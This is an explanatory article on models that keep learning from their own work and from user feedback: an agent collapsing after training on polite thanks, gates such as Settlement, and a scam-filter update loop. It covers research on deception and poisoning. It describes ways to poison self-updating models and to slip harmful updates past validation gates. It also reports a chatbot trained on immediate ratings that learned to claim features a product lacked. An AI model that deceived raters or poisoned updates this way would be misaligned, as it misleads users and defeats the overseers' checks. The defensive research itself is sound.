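Filtering out unreliable users made BlenderBot's reward model slightly more accurate in a single round of training. When a model learns every day, each update also affects the work it learns from next. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, preprint, November 2026) followed this process for up to a year in 127 runs, all with simulated users.

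### The daily cycle

The agent is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3, small enough to run on a phone. In most of the experiments, it works in WebShop, a simulated online store. It reads a request, searches, opens product pages and buys something, unless it reaches the 15-step limit first. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request.

The model's original weights never change. All the learning happens in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, in a daily cycle:

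1. The agent attempts 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge picks the attempts that are good enough to learn from, which become the day's lessons.
3. At night, the system trains the adapter to repeat the agent's actions in these lessons and in recent earlier ones.
4. In the morning, the agent takes an exam of 50 held-out tasks that it never learns from. The exam score is its average match, from 0 to 100.

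The experiments mainly compared different judges. The table gives average exam scores after 14 days. Agents that never trained scored 14.

| Judge | What it uses | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score, accepting 0.5 or more | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's intended reaction, read without error | 42 |
| Agent alone | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| Agent with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction | 23 |
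| Separate reader, first version | The request and the user's reaction | 40, in a later experiment |

No deployed system has the first two judges. The separate reader is a second small model that stays fixed during a run, so the agent cannot change how it is judged. If any judge except the true outcome rejects an attempt, the agent tries again with the user's comment as a hint. The agent learns from each successful retry and also learns to prefer it to the failed attempt.

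### A year of judging its own work

With the true outcome as judge, the exam score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Almost all of this gain came from the agent finishing more purchases. Before training, it bought something on 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average, which gives an overall score of about 13 (0.19 × 67). By day 14 it bought something on 99% of tasks, with an average of 63, which gives about 62 (0.99 × 63). The agent had learned to press the "Buy Now" button rather than to choose better products, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills.

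Agents that judged their own work also improved quickly at first. By day 7 they averaged 55 when judging alone and 45 when they also saw the user's words. By day 14, all nine of these runs had fallen below their day-7 scores.

Running longer did not help the agent that also saw the user's words. In five year-long runs, it peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, was back near its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at an average of 5. Three of the five runs ended at 0. A single year-long run that used the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week.

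### Polite thanks for failed purchases

In the first experiments, users said nothing 20% of the time and otherwise reacted with a fixed kind of sentence for each outcome. The first reader handled these reactions fairly well. It accepted at most seven lessons per run in 14 days, and four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59.

Kongsilp then made the users more realistic. If the agent bought nothing, the user typically gave up half of the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and stayed silent the rest. Another language model wrote the users' messages to suit a personality such as blunt, picky or polite. Kongsilp also built a second reader, trained on 47,800 reactions labelled by a larger model.

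One user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", and left. The second reader gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence, so the agent trained on that attempt.

In three of the five runs, the agent trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. Exam scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. The agent accepted so few lessons at first that a single bad one could make up most of a night's training. The bad lessons also reinforced the agent's existing tendency to finish without buying anything, which it had done on about 80% of tasks.

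After the collapse, the agent rarely bought anything, so users had little to approve of. Failed attempts made up at least 96% of all the lessons in these runs. The misleading reactions were label noise rather than deliberate poisoning, but a hostile user could do the same damage by thanking a new agent for a few failures.

### Asking whether the user gave a verdict

The third reader first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort do not count. If the verdict is clear, the reader then decides whether it is positive. The agent learns from the reaction only if the reader is sufficiently confident in both judgments.

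Kongsilp tested the second and third readers on the same 2,622 recorded reactions. The third, stricter reader misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

A rough calculation shows why this helped. An untrained agent buys nothing in about 24 of its 30 daily attempts, and in about 12 of those 24 the user gives up. If the reader misreads 15.8% of the users who give up, the agent gets about two false lessons on its first night. If it misreads 1%, only about one run in nine gets any false lessons that night.

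In the experiment, one of the five runs learned from a single give-up on the first night and collapsed to 0. The other four scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp designed the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and the instructions for labelling its training data included an example almost identical to the loafers message.

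### Clean lessons that ran out

The four successful runs then declined, from scores between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. The strict reader accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 from the true outcome.

The shortage may explain the decline, but Kongsilp left the cause open. Some earlier runs had even fewer lessons but kept their gains throughout their 14 days. The decline may be partly due to overfitting to a small set of ageing examples, since each night's training reused the latest 40 to 50 lessons. That many lessons took about two days to collect at 20 a day, but more than three weeks at two a day. Kongsilp proposed limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity alone causes the decline.

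The exam could have served as a validation gate, but Kongsilp used it only to measure progress. Each day began with the newest adapter, even if it had scored badly. A gate that compared each score with the previous day's would probably have caught the first-night collapses. It could have missed the slow decline, which averaged less than one point a day, unless it also compared each new adapter with the best earlier one. Such a gate needs some tasks with known answers, but far fewer than the agent needs for training.

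Another option is to freeze the model's weights and have it learn by storing feedback in a memory, as the agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) do. An operator who finds a bad lesson in the memory could delete it, which is much harder once the lesson has been trained into the weights.

### Customers who cannot see the outcome

Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the customers, who saw the conversation but not the database, whereas WebShop's simulated users knew whether the purchase was right. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs for each combination of model and judge.

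About 80% of the lessons were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it even though it hadn't completed the task. The reader classified the thanks as a clear verdict with 99% confidence. The customer's approval was sincere, like the ratings behind the GPT-4o update, and the reader classified this approval correctly, so a better reader would not have solved the problem.

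Approval is weak evidence when most attempts fail. In a test before training, the reader approved 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, if one task in ten succeeded, 100 conversations would produce about five approved successes and five approved failures.

On airline tasks, the reader approved only 6% of successes but 30% of failures, so approval suggested that the agent had failed. One reason may be that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers are less likely to thank it for refusing.

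The larger of the two agents, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of exam tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days of learning from customers' reactions. Agents trained on the true outcome also declined, from 23% to 13%. Three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where their score rose from 28% to 35%. Their score on telecom tasks, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Correct lessons may narrow an agent's skills if they cover too few kinds of task. The difference between the final scores of 4% and 13% was not statistically significant, with only three runs for each kind of feedback.

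People can also approve of advice before they learn its consequences. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used shopping chatbots and rated them on a five-point scale, once before and once after learning whether the product met their requirements. Both chatbots had been trained on ratings from a language model playing a customer. For one chatbot, the simulated customer gave its ratings before knowing the outcome, and for the other, after seeing some of the likely outcome.

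| Ratings used in training | People's first rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first rating, so a trial based on immediate satisfaction would not have distinguished between them. In simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but worsened the real outcomes. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that a product had a feature it lacked.

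*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes this problem theoretically. Training on ratings from people who see only part of what happened can reward a model for making its work look better than it is. Even if the developer knows exactly what the raters could see, the ratings may fit several accounts of what the raters want.

An operator can wait for later evidence, such as returned goods or cancelled bookings. Kongsilp suggested using such actions in place of users' words, since a polite customer may thank the agent for the wrong shoes but will still return them. However, waiting delays the model's response to natural drift.

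### A shrinking step size

Kongsilp also tested whether a different adapter could stop the self-judging agent's decline. One version halved its step size every four days, so the step size should have been an eighth of its starting value after two weeks. Two others froze older adapters and added new ones, and the fourth was the standard adapter with a constant step size.

All four averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14. Halving the step size did not prevent the decline. This agrees with what happens when estimating a mean, where a smaller step only delays the harm from persistently wrong feedback. The agent had also trained on its mistakes for more than a week at larger step sizes before the steps became small.

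This schedule changed the step size by date rather than in response to evidence about the data, so it was not change-aware. Kongsilp also did not test a smaller step on the first night, when one false lesson could do the most damage.

### Whether failed lessons caused the decline

Across 97 of the WebShop runs, Kongsilp compared the share of lessons that were failed attempts with the exam score on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that runs with a higher share of failures always scored lower.

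The correlation does not prove that the failures lowered the scores. Kongsilp pointed out that the relationship is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces mostly failed attempts to learn from. The runs with the true outcome also strengthen the correlation, since they had no failed lessons and all ended between 60 and 63. Without them, the correlation was −0.61. Those runs also differed in having no retries and no training on preferences. Among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures predicted the score only weakly.

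The first night offers better evidence because all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted a lesson and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. But a reader that accepts a failed attempt on the first night may well accept more later, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the first mistake.

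In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that incorrect training examples can reduce how much a model learns. They trained a Qwen3 model on 1,300 of its own answers to programming problems and varied only the share that were correct.

| Correct answers in the training data | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
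| 25% | 1.9 points |

In a related test, replacing a quarter of the correct answers with wrong ones lowered performance by 1.6 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct answers had almost no effect, as long as enough remained to fill the same number of training places. A strict judge therefore does little harm when there are plenty of good attempts, which Kongsilp's third reader did not have.

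Zhou and colleagues' results also differ from Kongsilp's because their model still improved when 75% of its lessons were wrong. They started each training run from the same earlier model and included reference solutions in the data. Kongsilp's agent kept training the same adapter on its own work, so one night's errors could affect the next day's lessons. Restarting from a trusted version and mixing in trusted examples may therefore limit the damage from bad feedback.

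The kind of grading error may matter as well as the number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic graders, found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training collapsed when the grader accepted every wrong answer that contained a certain feature, but was almost normal when it accepted only half of them. A shopping agent could learn to trigger this kind of error by buying nothing, since users may respond with polite thanks that the grader mistakes for approval.

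### Corrections that models cannot supply themselves

Kongsilp's judges mainly reduce a reaction to yes or no, but users often explain what went wrong. Researchers disagree about how useful these comments are. Liu, Zhang and Choi's *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that using the content of feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the usual way of testing feedback hides its value. They put errors into good answers, for example by replacing one software library's name with another's. They then asked two models to revise each answer with and without a simulated user's comment, and repeated the test with comments from real conversations. The table shows how often a revision fixed the problem.

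| Reviser and data | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

In a smaller test, even a comment that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on planted errors to about 60%.

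The researchers then took cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. On real conversations, it chose the successful revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. It often favoured better style over the right correction. A model acting as a judge also had more trouble recognising errors that it could not fix without help.

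A validation gate that relies on a language model's preferences could therefore reject an update that teaches the model something new. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers without training any on the comments. They also removed about half of the real feedback because it reflected personal preferences or would not help other users.

The figures for real conversations are also less certain. Another model labeled whether each revision fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with human checks. The labels mainly reflected whether the revision did what the user asked, so a revision that followed a false or planted correction could count as a success.

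## Keeping an update only if it helps on independent text

Kongsilp's shopping agent trained on its own attempts each night and kept every new version, however badly it scored. A language model that updates its weights as it writes runs the same risk within a single document, because what it learns from its own text affects what it writes next. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, October 2026) measures the damage from this loop and tests a validation gate called Settlement, which checks each new state of the model on text from outside the loop.

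### A model that learns while it runs

Most language models keep the same weights while people use them. In *test-time training*, a model changes some of its weights as it processes text, which lets it store information in them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduced TTT-E2E, the main version that Luo and colleagues studied.

TTT-E2E is designed for long documents. An ordinary language model compares each new token, a word or part of a word, with every earlier one, so it slows down as the text grows. TTT-E2E looks back over only the last 8,192 tokens and relies on its changing weights for anything older. It works through the text in chunks:

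1. The model predicts each of the next 1,024 tokens from the ones before it.
2. It takes one gradient step that would have improved those predictions.
3. It continues with the updated weights.

Only layers in the last quarter of the network change. With 128,000 tokens of text, the 3-billion-parameter version ran 2.7 times as fast as a model that attends to all the text.

The method needs no labels because it always treats the next token as the right answer. It also uses the model's own output as feedback, taking a gradient step on this text once the model has written 1,024 tokens.

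### How the damage builds up

Luo and colleagues gave each model the first eight chunks of a book and had it write 105 more. At 15 points during the writing, they measured how well the model predicted later passages of the same book, then restored its state from before the test so that the test could not affect the rest of the run. One version of the model kept every update from its own text, while the other read its own text but discarded those updates.

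They measured how well the model predicted text by its average loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is in *nats*, and each extra nat divides the typical probability of the right token by e, or about 2.7.

| Model size (parameters) | Extra loss on human text from keeping the updates | Typical probability of the right token divided by |
|---|---|---|
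| 125 million | 3.01 nats | 20 |
| 760 million | 6.00 nats | 400 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 nats | 1.5 |

The smallest model ended up giving the right token a typical probability of about 1 in 600, compared with 1 in 30 for the version that discarded its updates. The largest model degraded least, but this doesn't show that bigger models are safer, because the models also differed in training.

A short test would have missed the problem, because the two versions stayed close over the first 8,000 tokens of the model's own writing and separated only later. By the end of a similar test, the small model's writing was almost entirely repetition.

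Ordinary training methods can cause the same failure. Luo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser to update Qwen3-4B, a standard language model. Training the model on its own text raised its loss on human text by 1.23 nats, while training it on human text with the same settings lowered that loss by 0.17 nats.

### The loop between updates and later text

To check whether machine-written text is simply bad training data, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model write all the text while a separate copy learned from it. The learner still trained on machine-written text after every chunk, but its updates could no longer affect later text. Its extra loss was only 0.05 nats at the smallest size and 0.07 at the middle one, so breaking the loop removed 98.3% and 98.8% of the damage. The researchers did not report this comparison for the largest model.

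A short calculation shows why learning from one's own text need not do harm by itself. If a model writes by sampling from its full distribution p, the average direction of its updates is

Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. An infinitely small step therefore has no effect on average. Real steps are larger, and the models in the main test never chose the least likely tokens, so each update tended to make likely tokens even likelier. Allowing all tokens cut the damage at the end of the stream to 1.45 nats, but the loss was still rising.

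How far the weights moved was a poor measure of harm. In a related test, they moved by 0.9% in the harmful loop, 1.4% when the learner trained on the frozen copy's text, and 1.8% when it trained on human text, which improved its predictions. A limit on total movement would have restricted the useful learning first.

An update's fit to its own source is also a misleading measure of whether it helps. Luo and colleagues made two identical copies of a model partway through the loop and kept the next update in only one of them. On average, keeping the update lowered the loss on the chunk it came from by 0.035 nats but raised the loss on the next human passage by 0.038. That increase grew from 0.006 near the start of the stream to 0.113 near the end.

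### How Settlement works

Settlement therefore judges an update on text that the update did not come from. Let W be the model's current weights and δ a proposed change:

1. The system computes δ from a chunk of text but does not apply it yet.
2. When a new passage q of human text arrives, the system measures the loss L on it twice, once with W and once with W + δ. The model does not learn from q during this test.
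3. It calculates A = L(q; W) − L(q; W + δ), which is positive if the change helps.
4. It keeps the change if A is at least 0 and discards it otherwise.
5. It tests the next proposed change on top of those it has already accepted.

If no new human text arrives, the system uses a passage it saved earlier.

At the smallest size, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates from the model's own text. The final loss was 0.07 nats higher than that of a model that discarded them all, whereas keeping them all added 3.18 nats on the same books. At the middle size, it accepted 18 of 312 updates, and the final loss was 0.02 nats lower than with all of them discarded. Neither the 0.07 nor the 0.02 nat difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

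Because a gate could get these results by rejecting every update, the researchers also ran Settlement on a stream of only human text, where it accepted 89 of 113 updates. The accepted updates improved the model's predictions by 0.053 nats over no learning, slightly more than the 0.045 nats from keeping every update. The gate can block most harmful updates while keeping most useful ones, although the benefit of learning was small in this test.

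### Testing the combined state

The fifth step matters because updates that each help on their own can do harm when combined. Suppose an estimate is 0, the true value is 10, and four pending updates would each add 6. Any one of them reduces the error from 10 to 4, so all four pass when tested separately. Applying them all moves the estimate to 24, an error of 14. A gate that tests each update on top of those already accepted accepts the first two and rejects the others, which leaves the estimate at 12, an error of 2.

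Luo and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model. They tested 113 updates from human text separately against the same starting weights, and all of them passed. Applying them together made the loss 1.09 nats worse than no learning. Testing a spam filter's messages one at a time has a related weakness.

*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gate for robots that learn as they work. The old state keeps controlling the robot while the system tests a new one on the camera images that follow, so the new state can't influence the evidence used to judge it. The system adopts the new state only if it predicts the important parts of those images better, does so in most of them, and is no worse overall. The complete system, which also had other new parts, raised the average success rate by 3.2 percentage points over a comparable learning robot in one set of simulated tasks.

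### Smaller steps and regular resets

A smaller step size is simpler than a gate, but it works poorly when errors compound. Suppose each update increases the current error by 4%, so that it doubles in about 18 updates. If a step one quarter the size reduces that growth to 1%, the error still doubles after about 70 updates.

In a direct comparison on four books, learning without protection added 3.06 nats, quarter-sized updates added 0.90, and Settlement with full-sized updates added 0.04. The next table also shows how much useful learning was lost, but its rows are only roughly comparable because they come from tests on different books.

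| Method | Damage without protection | Damage left | Benefit kept when learning from human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-sized updates | 1.19 nats | 0.92 nats | 74% |
| Updates a sixteenth of the size | 1.19 nats | 0.39 nats | 45% |
| Reset of the changing weights every 8 chunks | 3.01 nats | 0.17 nats | 44% |
| Settlement | 3.18 nats | 0.07 nats | 119% |

The frequent reset rolls the model back on a fixed schedule. It removed 94% of the damage but also erased whatever the model had learned from human text. Resetting every 32 chunks left 1.92 nats of damage.

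Smaller steps worked for Qwen3-4B. With a learning rate ten times lower, the extra loss was 0.03 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the model kept about 83% of the benefit from human text. The damage might still have appeared in a longer stream.

Shrinking every update equally is inefficient, partly because a few passages caused most of the harm and the harmless updates are weakened as much as the harmful ones. The researchers took a late passage from each of 24 recorded streams and had the model learn from it in three different starting states, which gave 72 measurements. The median harm was 0.006 nats and the average was 0.75. All 12 measurements above 0.5 nats came from four of the 24 streams.

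Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, gave repeated phrases less weight. If a phrase has already appeared f times in an agent's training text, each token in it gets a weight of 1/(1 + f), down to a set minimum, so three earlier appearances reduce the weight to a quarter. This raised success on household tasks by up to five percentage points. In the much longer streams that Luo and colleagues studied, however, weighting by repetition left 1.56 of 2.89 nats of damage.

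Inserting human text at regular intervals also interrupted the loop, even without a gate. When evenly spaced human text replaced 20% of the model's chunks, only 7% of the damage remained. When it replaced 31%, 6% of the damage remained with even spacing, but 60% remained when the human text came in clusters, leaving up to 12 model-written chunks in a row.

### When the source labels are wrong

If a system knows which text is human-written, it can skip the gate and learn only from that text. Luo and colleagues compared this filter with Settlement on a mixture of 40 human-written and 73 machine-written chunks, then mislabeled a growing share of the chunks.

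| Wrong labels | Loss when filtering by label | Loss with Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.807 | 3.820 |
| 21.2% | 3.838 | 3.829 |
| 38.9% | 3.858 | 3.822 |
| 61.9% | 3.924 | 3.827 |
| 100% | 4.254 | 3.824 |

The filter did slightly better when the labels were right. Settlement had the lower average loss when at least 21.2% of the labels were wrong, but the difference was statistically clear only at 38.9% and above. An operator with reasonably accurate labels would therefore gain little from Settlement in this setting.

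The last row is puzzling, because Settlement also used the labels to find human text for its tests. With every label wrong, it should have been testing updates on machine-written text, yet it accepted all the updates from human text and none of the others. The model may have degraded little enough that its own writing still worked as a test, or Settlement may have relied on passages saved from the start, but the paper doesn't establish which.

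### Agents that learn from their own actions

A source label doesn't help when an agent learns only from its own actions, because every update has the same source. The researchers tested this case in WebShop, the simulated store that Kongsilp used. A Qwen3-4B agent did 900 shopping tasks in each of five runs. After every 25 tasks, Settlement compared the current agent with an updated copy on ten validation tasks and kept the copy only if its average score was higher. Across the five runs, it accepted 10 of 180 updates.

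| Method | Requests met exactly | Average score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Keep every update | 10.5% | 0.44 |
| Learn from a frozen copy's actions | 18.0% | 0.37 |
| Settlement | 18.5% | 0.38 |

Settlement met the most requests exactly, but it beat no learning by less than four of the 150 final tasks. The final tasks may also have overlapped with the validation tasks, because the researchers drew both from the same pool without keeping them separate. All these success rates are low. Agents in *Skill-V* (2026) reached 85.9%, though they were trained and tested under a different procedure.

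Although Settlement chose updates by average score, the agent that kept every update had a higher average score than the gated agent. Ten validation tasks may have been too few to detect small improvements. Unprotected learning also looks harmful on one of the two measures but not the other, so the choice of test score can determine which updates a gate should keep.

The danger of unprotected learning was clearer in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen agent attempted 274 tasks in a row, the last 134 from a set labelled unseen. The researchers tried two update sizes, one twice the other, and did three runs with each. When the agent kept every update, two of the three runs at each size completed none of the unseen tasks. With Settlement, the agent completed an average of 91% of these tasks with the smaller updates and 90% with the larger ones, compared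 with 87% for an agent that never learned.

The gate prevented collapse. Over all 274 tasks, Settlement averaged 83% to 84%, compared with 82% without learning, but that difference is too small to establish a benefit from three runs.

The checks also added many task attempts. In each of the 12 checks in a run, the current agent and the updated copy each attempted 20 tasks, which made 480 validation attempts for 274 real tasks. Even with 20 tasks, a check can reliably detect only large differences. If the current agent and the copy each have an 85% chance of completing any task, and their results are independent, the copy will score higher by chance in about 41% of checks. A copy that can no longer complete any tasks would almost never pass.

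### Attackers and the supply of human text

None of these experiments included an attacker who chose text to get past the gate. The bad updates came from the model's own behaviour or from random labelling errors. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could steer a model that learns in use by choosing the text it learns from, and that a loss-based check on a fixed set of examples flagged none of the successful attacks. That check differed from Settlement, but the result shows that a loss measured on a fixed set can miss a deliberate attack.

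An attacker could exploit Settlement's rule in at least two ways. The rule uses only the total loss on a passage, so it can accept an update that lowers that loss while teaching the model something false about a rare topic, much as average tests missed poisoned chat ratings. The attacker might also supply the text used as the test. If two passages in a row repeat the same false claim, learning it from the first can help the model predict the second. A person could write both passages, so human-written text is not automatically a trusted set.

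Taking the test text from a source the attacker cannot reach would prevent the second attack. But the test text also has to resemble the text the model will process. In the main experiments it came from the same books as the final evaluation, a closer match than most operators could expect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a theoretical study of retraining on filtered machine-written data, likewise found that the outcome depends on the filter's bias.

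Recent human text is also getting harder to identify. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, point out that as machine-written text increases on the web, it is more likely to end up in training data. An operator can set aside text from before machine-written text became common, but it goes out of date, like the stored answers in any trusted set.

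## A worked example of the safeguards combined

Luo and colleagues tested a validation gate on its own. An operator could combine a gate with clipping, a change-aware step size and rollback in a single update loop, as in the example below. This loop has not been tested, and its thresholds are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a phone company runs a filter that marks text messages as scams or genuine. The filter handles 100,000 messages a day, classifies about 95% of them correctly and learns from users who report its mistakes. The trusted set is a random sample of 10,000 messages, labeled by paid reviewers who check the senders and links.

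```
live = reference = the tested starting model
step = SMALL

every day:
    reports   = today's reports, with a cap per report and per user
    candidate = update(live, reports, step)

    if candidate is not clearly worse than live on the trusted set
       and passes the test for each sensitive topic:
        save a copy of live
        live = candidate

    if the change detector raises an alarm about a topic:
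        fresh = reviewers' labels for 50 random recent messages on it
        if live is wrong on many more of these than before:
            replace the old trusted messages on that topic
            step = LARGE for that topic until its errors are back to normal
        else:
            set aside the suspect reports

after every 10 accepted updates:
    if live is over 1 point worse than reference on the trusted set,
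       or clearly worse on any sensitive topic:
        live = reference
```

In this loop, an alarm only prompts reviewers to check whether the filter is making more mistakes. It does not increase the step size by itself, so planted reports cannot speed up learning unless the reviewers' labels match them.

Evidence from network security supports this rule. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic and retrain after an alarm. Across 250 alarms, the detector's score was almost uncorrelated with whether the retrained model would do better than the old one (correlations between −0.01 and 0.05). The new model helped more when the old model's recent accuracy was lower (correlations of about −0.7), partly because a failing model has more room for improvement.

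### What the gate can detect

To compare two versions of the filter, the company runs both on the same trusted messages. Only messages that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If these make up a share q of n messages and the versions are about equally good, the standard error of the difference in accuracy, or its typical random error, is

√(q/n)

With q = 4%, this is 0.63 percentage points for 1,000 messages and 0.2 points for 10,000. In the larger set, only one of the two versions is correct on 400 messages. An update that truly lowers accuracy by 0.2 points would on average make 210 of these answers wrong and correct the other 190. A harmless update would look at least that bad by chance about 16% of the time.

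The company therefore has to decide how much evidence to require. The table shows an update's chance of passing under three possible rules, given 10,000 trusted messages.

| True effect of the update | Accept unless it looks at least 0.4 points worse | Accept if it looks no worse | Accept only if it looks at least 0.4 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.2 points | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| None | 98% | 50% | 2% |
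| Gains 0.2 points | 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| Gains 0.6 points | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 84% |

The strictest rule blocks nearly all harmful updates but also most small improvements. One day's reports will rarely improve the filter by much, so the loop uses the most lenient rule, which stops large failures but lets many small losses through.

### Small losses that add up

If fifty accepted updates each lower a model's score by 0.2 points, the score falls by 10 points, even though each version looks about as good as the one before. Medical researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software that changes after approval.

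In one simulation, each update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update only with the current version, and allowed a loss of up to 5 points on either measure, did not stop the decline. Rules that compared each update with all earlier approved versions limited it.

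The loop uses a simpler comparison, against one fixed reference version. After ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.2 points, the filter is 2 points less accurate than the reference. If one version is right and the other wrong on 10% of the trusted messages, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 points, so a limit of 1 point would almost certainly catch the loss.

The phone company should replace the reference when a new version proves clearly better, and after any confirmed change in the right answers. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then went through periods of decline and improvement. A rule that always compared them with the original model performed worst, because a model could lose most of its later gains and still pass.

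### Separate tests for sensitive topics

Suppose an attacker wants the filter to block messages from one small courier, which make up 0.1% of traffic. About ten of the 10,000 trusted messages come from that courier. Even if the filter gets all ten wrong, its score falls by only 0.1 points, half the standard error, so neither the daily gate nor the comparison with the reference is likely to catch the attack.

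A separate test with 200 of the courier's messages would be much more sensitive. If an update changes ten answers and makes all ten wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an update equally likely to help or harm each answer would do this only once in 1,024 times.

With 20 such topics, the company needs 4,000 extra labels. If each test wrongly fails 1 in 1,000 harmless updates, about 2% of harmless updates will fail at least one test. The company also has to guess which topics an attacker might choose.

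### Four situations

Random label noise, such as accidental taps, has little effect because small steps average over many reports. But if an app redesign puts two buttons too close together, accidental reports may rise enough to set off the alarm. The reviewers then find that the filter is as accurate as before, so the step stays small. If most of the accidental reports err in the same direction, they can slowly bias the filter, but the comparison with the reference should reveal this.

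**A genuine sudden change.** Delivery notices make up 5% of messages, and the filter lets them all through because only 5% of them are scams. Then the couriers move their notices to an app and scammers take over the old wording, which raises the share of scams among these messages to 90%. The alarm sounds, and the reviewers find about 45 scams among 50 random notices. The company replaces the old notices in the trusted set and increases the step. In the earlier mean-tracking example with clipping, the larger step allowed the estimate to follow a sudden jump in 57 updates instead of 567.

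If the reviewers take two days, about 9,000 scams get through while the company waits. The larger step also gives planted reports more influence, so an attacker might wait for a real change before sending them. Limiting the larger step to one topic reduces this risk but does not protect that topic.

**A planted burst.** Suppose the notices are still genuine, but attackers report them as scams in numbers that match the real change. A rule based only on the reports cannot tell the two cases apart. The reviewers can, because they find only two or three scams among 50 notices. The company sets the reports aside and keeps the step small. If the filter had adapted at once, it could have blocked 4,750 genuine notices a day. However, honest reports about delivery notices also have to wait until the company separates them from the planted ones.

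**Slow poisoning.** An attacker who reports a few of the small courier's messages each day may never set off the alarm. Each update may also pass the courier's test if it makes only three more of the 200 answers wrong. After ten such updates, 30 answers are wrong, and the comparison with the reference detects them.

If the company has no test for this courier, it may learn of the attack only from complaints. By then yesterday's version is poisoned too, so the company needs copies of the model that go back months. It should also keep the reports so it can restore an old version and retrain it without the attacker's data.

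### The cost in labels and delay

| Safeguard | Labels | Delay or other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each report and user | None | Slower response to real changes |
| Daily gate | 10,000 at the start, then perhaps 1,000 a month | Rejects about 2% of harmless updates |
| Tests for 20 sensitive topics | 4,000 at the start, plus renewals | Rejects about 2% of harmless updates |
| Confirmation of a change | 50 per alarm, and about 450 more to replace the old delivery notices | Two days in this example |
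| Comparison with the reference | None beyond the trusted sets | Damage can build up over ten updates |
| Saved versions | None | Storage, and the loss of useful learning after a rollback |

Reviewers have to label more inputs when the important cases are rare. If 1% of inputs are attacks, they have to check about 100 random inputs to find one. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that a gate with 32 random labels stopped being protective at this rate, because most samples contained no attacks. Checking inputs that had raised alerts reduced the labeling needed to find attacks by a factor of five to eight. The researchers still used a separate random sample to decide whether to accept the new model.

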